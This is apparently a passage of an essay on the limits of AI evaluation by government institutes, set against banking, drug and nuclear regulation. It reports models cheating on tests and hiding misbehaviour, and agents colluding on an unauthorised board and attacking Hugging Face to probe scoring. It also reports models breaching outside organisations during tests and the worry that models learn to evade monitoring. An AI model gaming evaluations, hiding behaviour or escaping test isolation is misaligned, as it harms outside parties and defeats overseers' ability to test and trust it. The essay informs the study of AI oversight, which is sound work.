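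Good results are therefore hard to interpret. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason a lot about the test environment, cheat openly and try to hide misbehaviour. METR found the openness somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI could also detect worse behaviour. If a later model seemed much better behaved, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. A bank supervisor seldom has to consider whether a higher capital ratio might be a bad sign.

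One solution is to make tests more realistic, as Seah and colleagues recommend. But a realistic test of hacking may need working networks and software, and in 2026 several evaluations reached real systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) describes an incident in July, when OpenAI was testing its agents' cyber abilities. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

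At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during evaluations its staff had set up incorrectly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The evaluations dated back to April. A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

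These were developers' own tests, and none of the reports suggests that a model escaped from a government institute's evaluation in the same way. But the institutes study the same abilities in the same kinds of models. The network's guidance recommends isolating the test environment and disabling internet access unless the test needs it. These precautions make an escape less likely but may also make the test easier for a model to recognise.

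### A record of accidents

Regulators in the older fields learned much of what they know from failures. The collapse of Herstatt Bank led to the creation of the Basel Committee, and the Fukushima accident led European regulators to look for missing generators and vents. Drug regulators collect reports of harmful reactions and compare them with the number of patients who took the medicine.

The incidents of 2026 give AI institutes something similar to start from. They are direct evidence that agents from two leading developers left their test environments, a risk testers could previously treat as hypothetical. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published reports, so other evaluators can look for the same weaknesses in their own setups. The attack also showed that a developer might be slow to notice a problem. According to the dates in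 OpenAI's incident report, Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

However, the record is not yet enough to estimate how often such incidents happen. Nobody has published the number of comparable evaluations that ended without an escape, so there is no equivalent of the number of patients. The 700 agents that joined the attack were exchanging messages, which makes them closer to one event than to 700. Developers must report serious incidents, but the European Commission learned of some incidents from the press, so there may be others that nobody outside the companies knows about.

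Evaluators also learn little about other dangers from the incidents. An agent's escape from a test doesn't show how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Governments have to rely on experiments and judgement to assess that danger, and they can't wait for an accident to learn whether their conclusions were right.

### What time could change

Drug and nuclear regulators also started work before their science was mature. American law did not require companies to prove that a medicine worked until 1962, more than 50 years after federal regulation of medicines began. American regulators had licensed dozens of power reactors before the first full study of accident probabilities appeared in 1975. They compensated partly by requiring wide safety margins, such as a strong building around the reactor in case their calculations were wrong. AI institutes can't order developers to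 add such margins, but this history is a good reason not to dismiss AI evaluation because it is immature.

Some differences could mostly be resolved with time and work. Evaluators could agree on when cheating counts as failure, because any consistent rule would make their results easier to compare. More joint tests would help them write clearer instructions for human and automated judges. The EU's reporting rules should gradually produce a better record of incidents, which other governments could learn from if the Commission shared it. Evaluators could also agree on which changes to a model require a new test, as device regulators have begun to do.

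Benchmark exhaustion would become a smaller problem if AI development slowed. More experience alone would not solve it. Evaluators can write harder tests and keep the questions private, but they would have to keep doing this for as long as models improve quickly.

Time is least likely to help with models that recognise tests, because a more capable model will probably be better at recognising them. Studying dangerous abilities under realistic conditions will also always carry some risk. Better isolation can reduce that risk, but it can't show whether a model behaves the same way outside the test. METR thinks that checking whether models are learning to evade monitoring requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which traditional pre-release testing does not provide.
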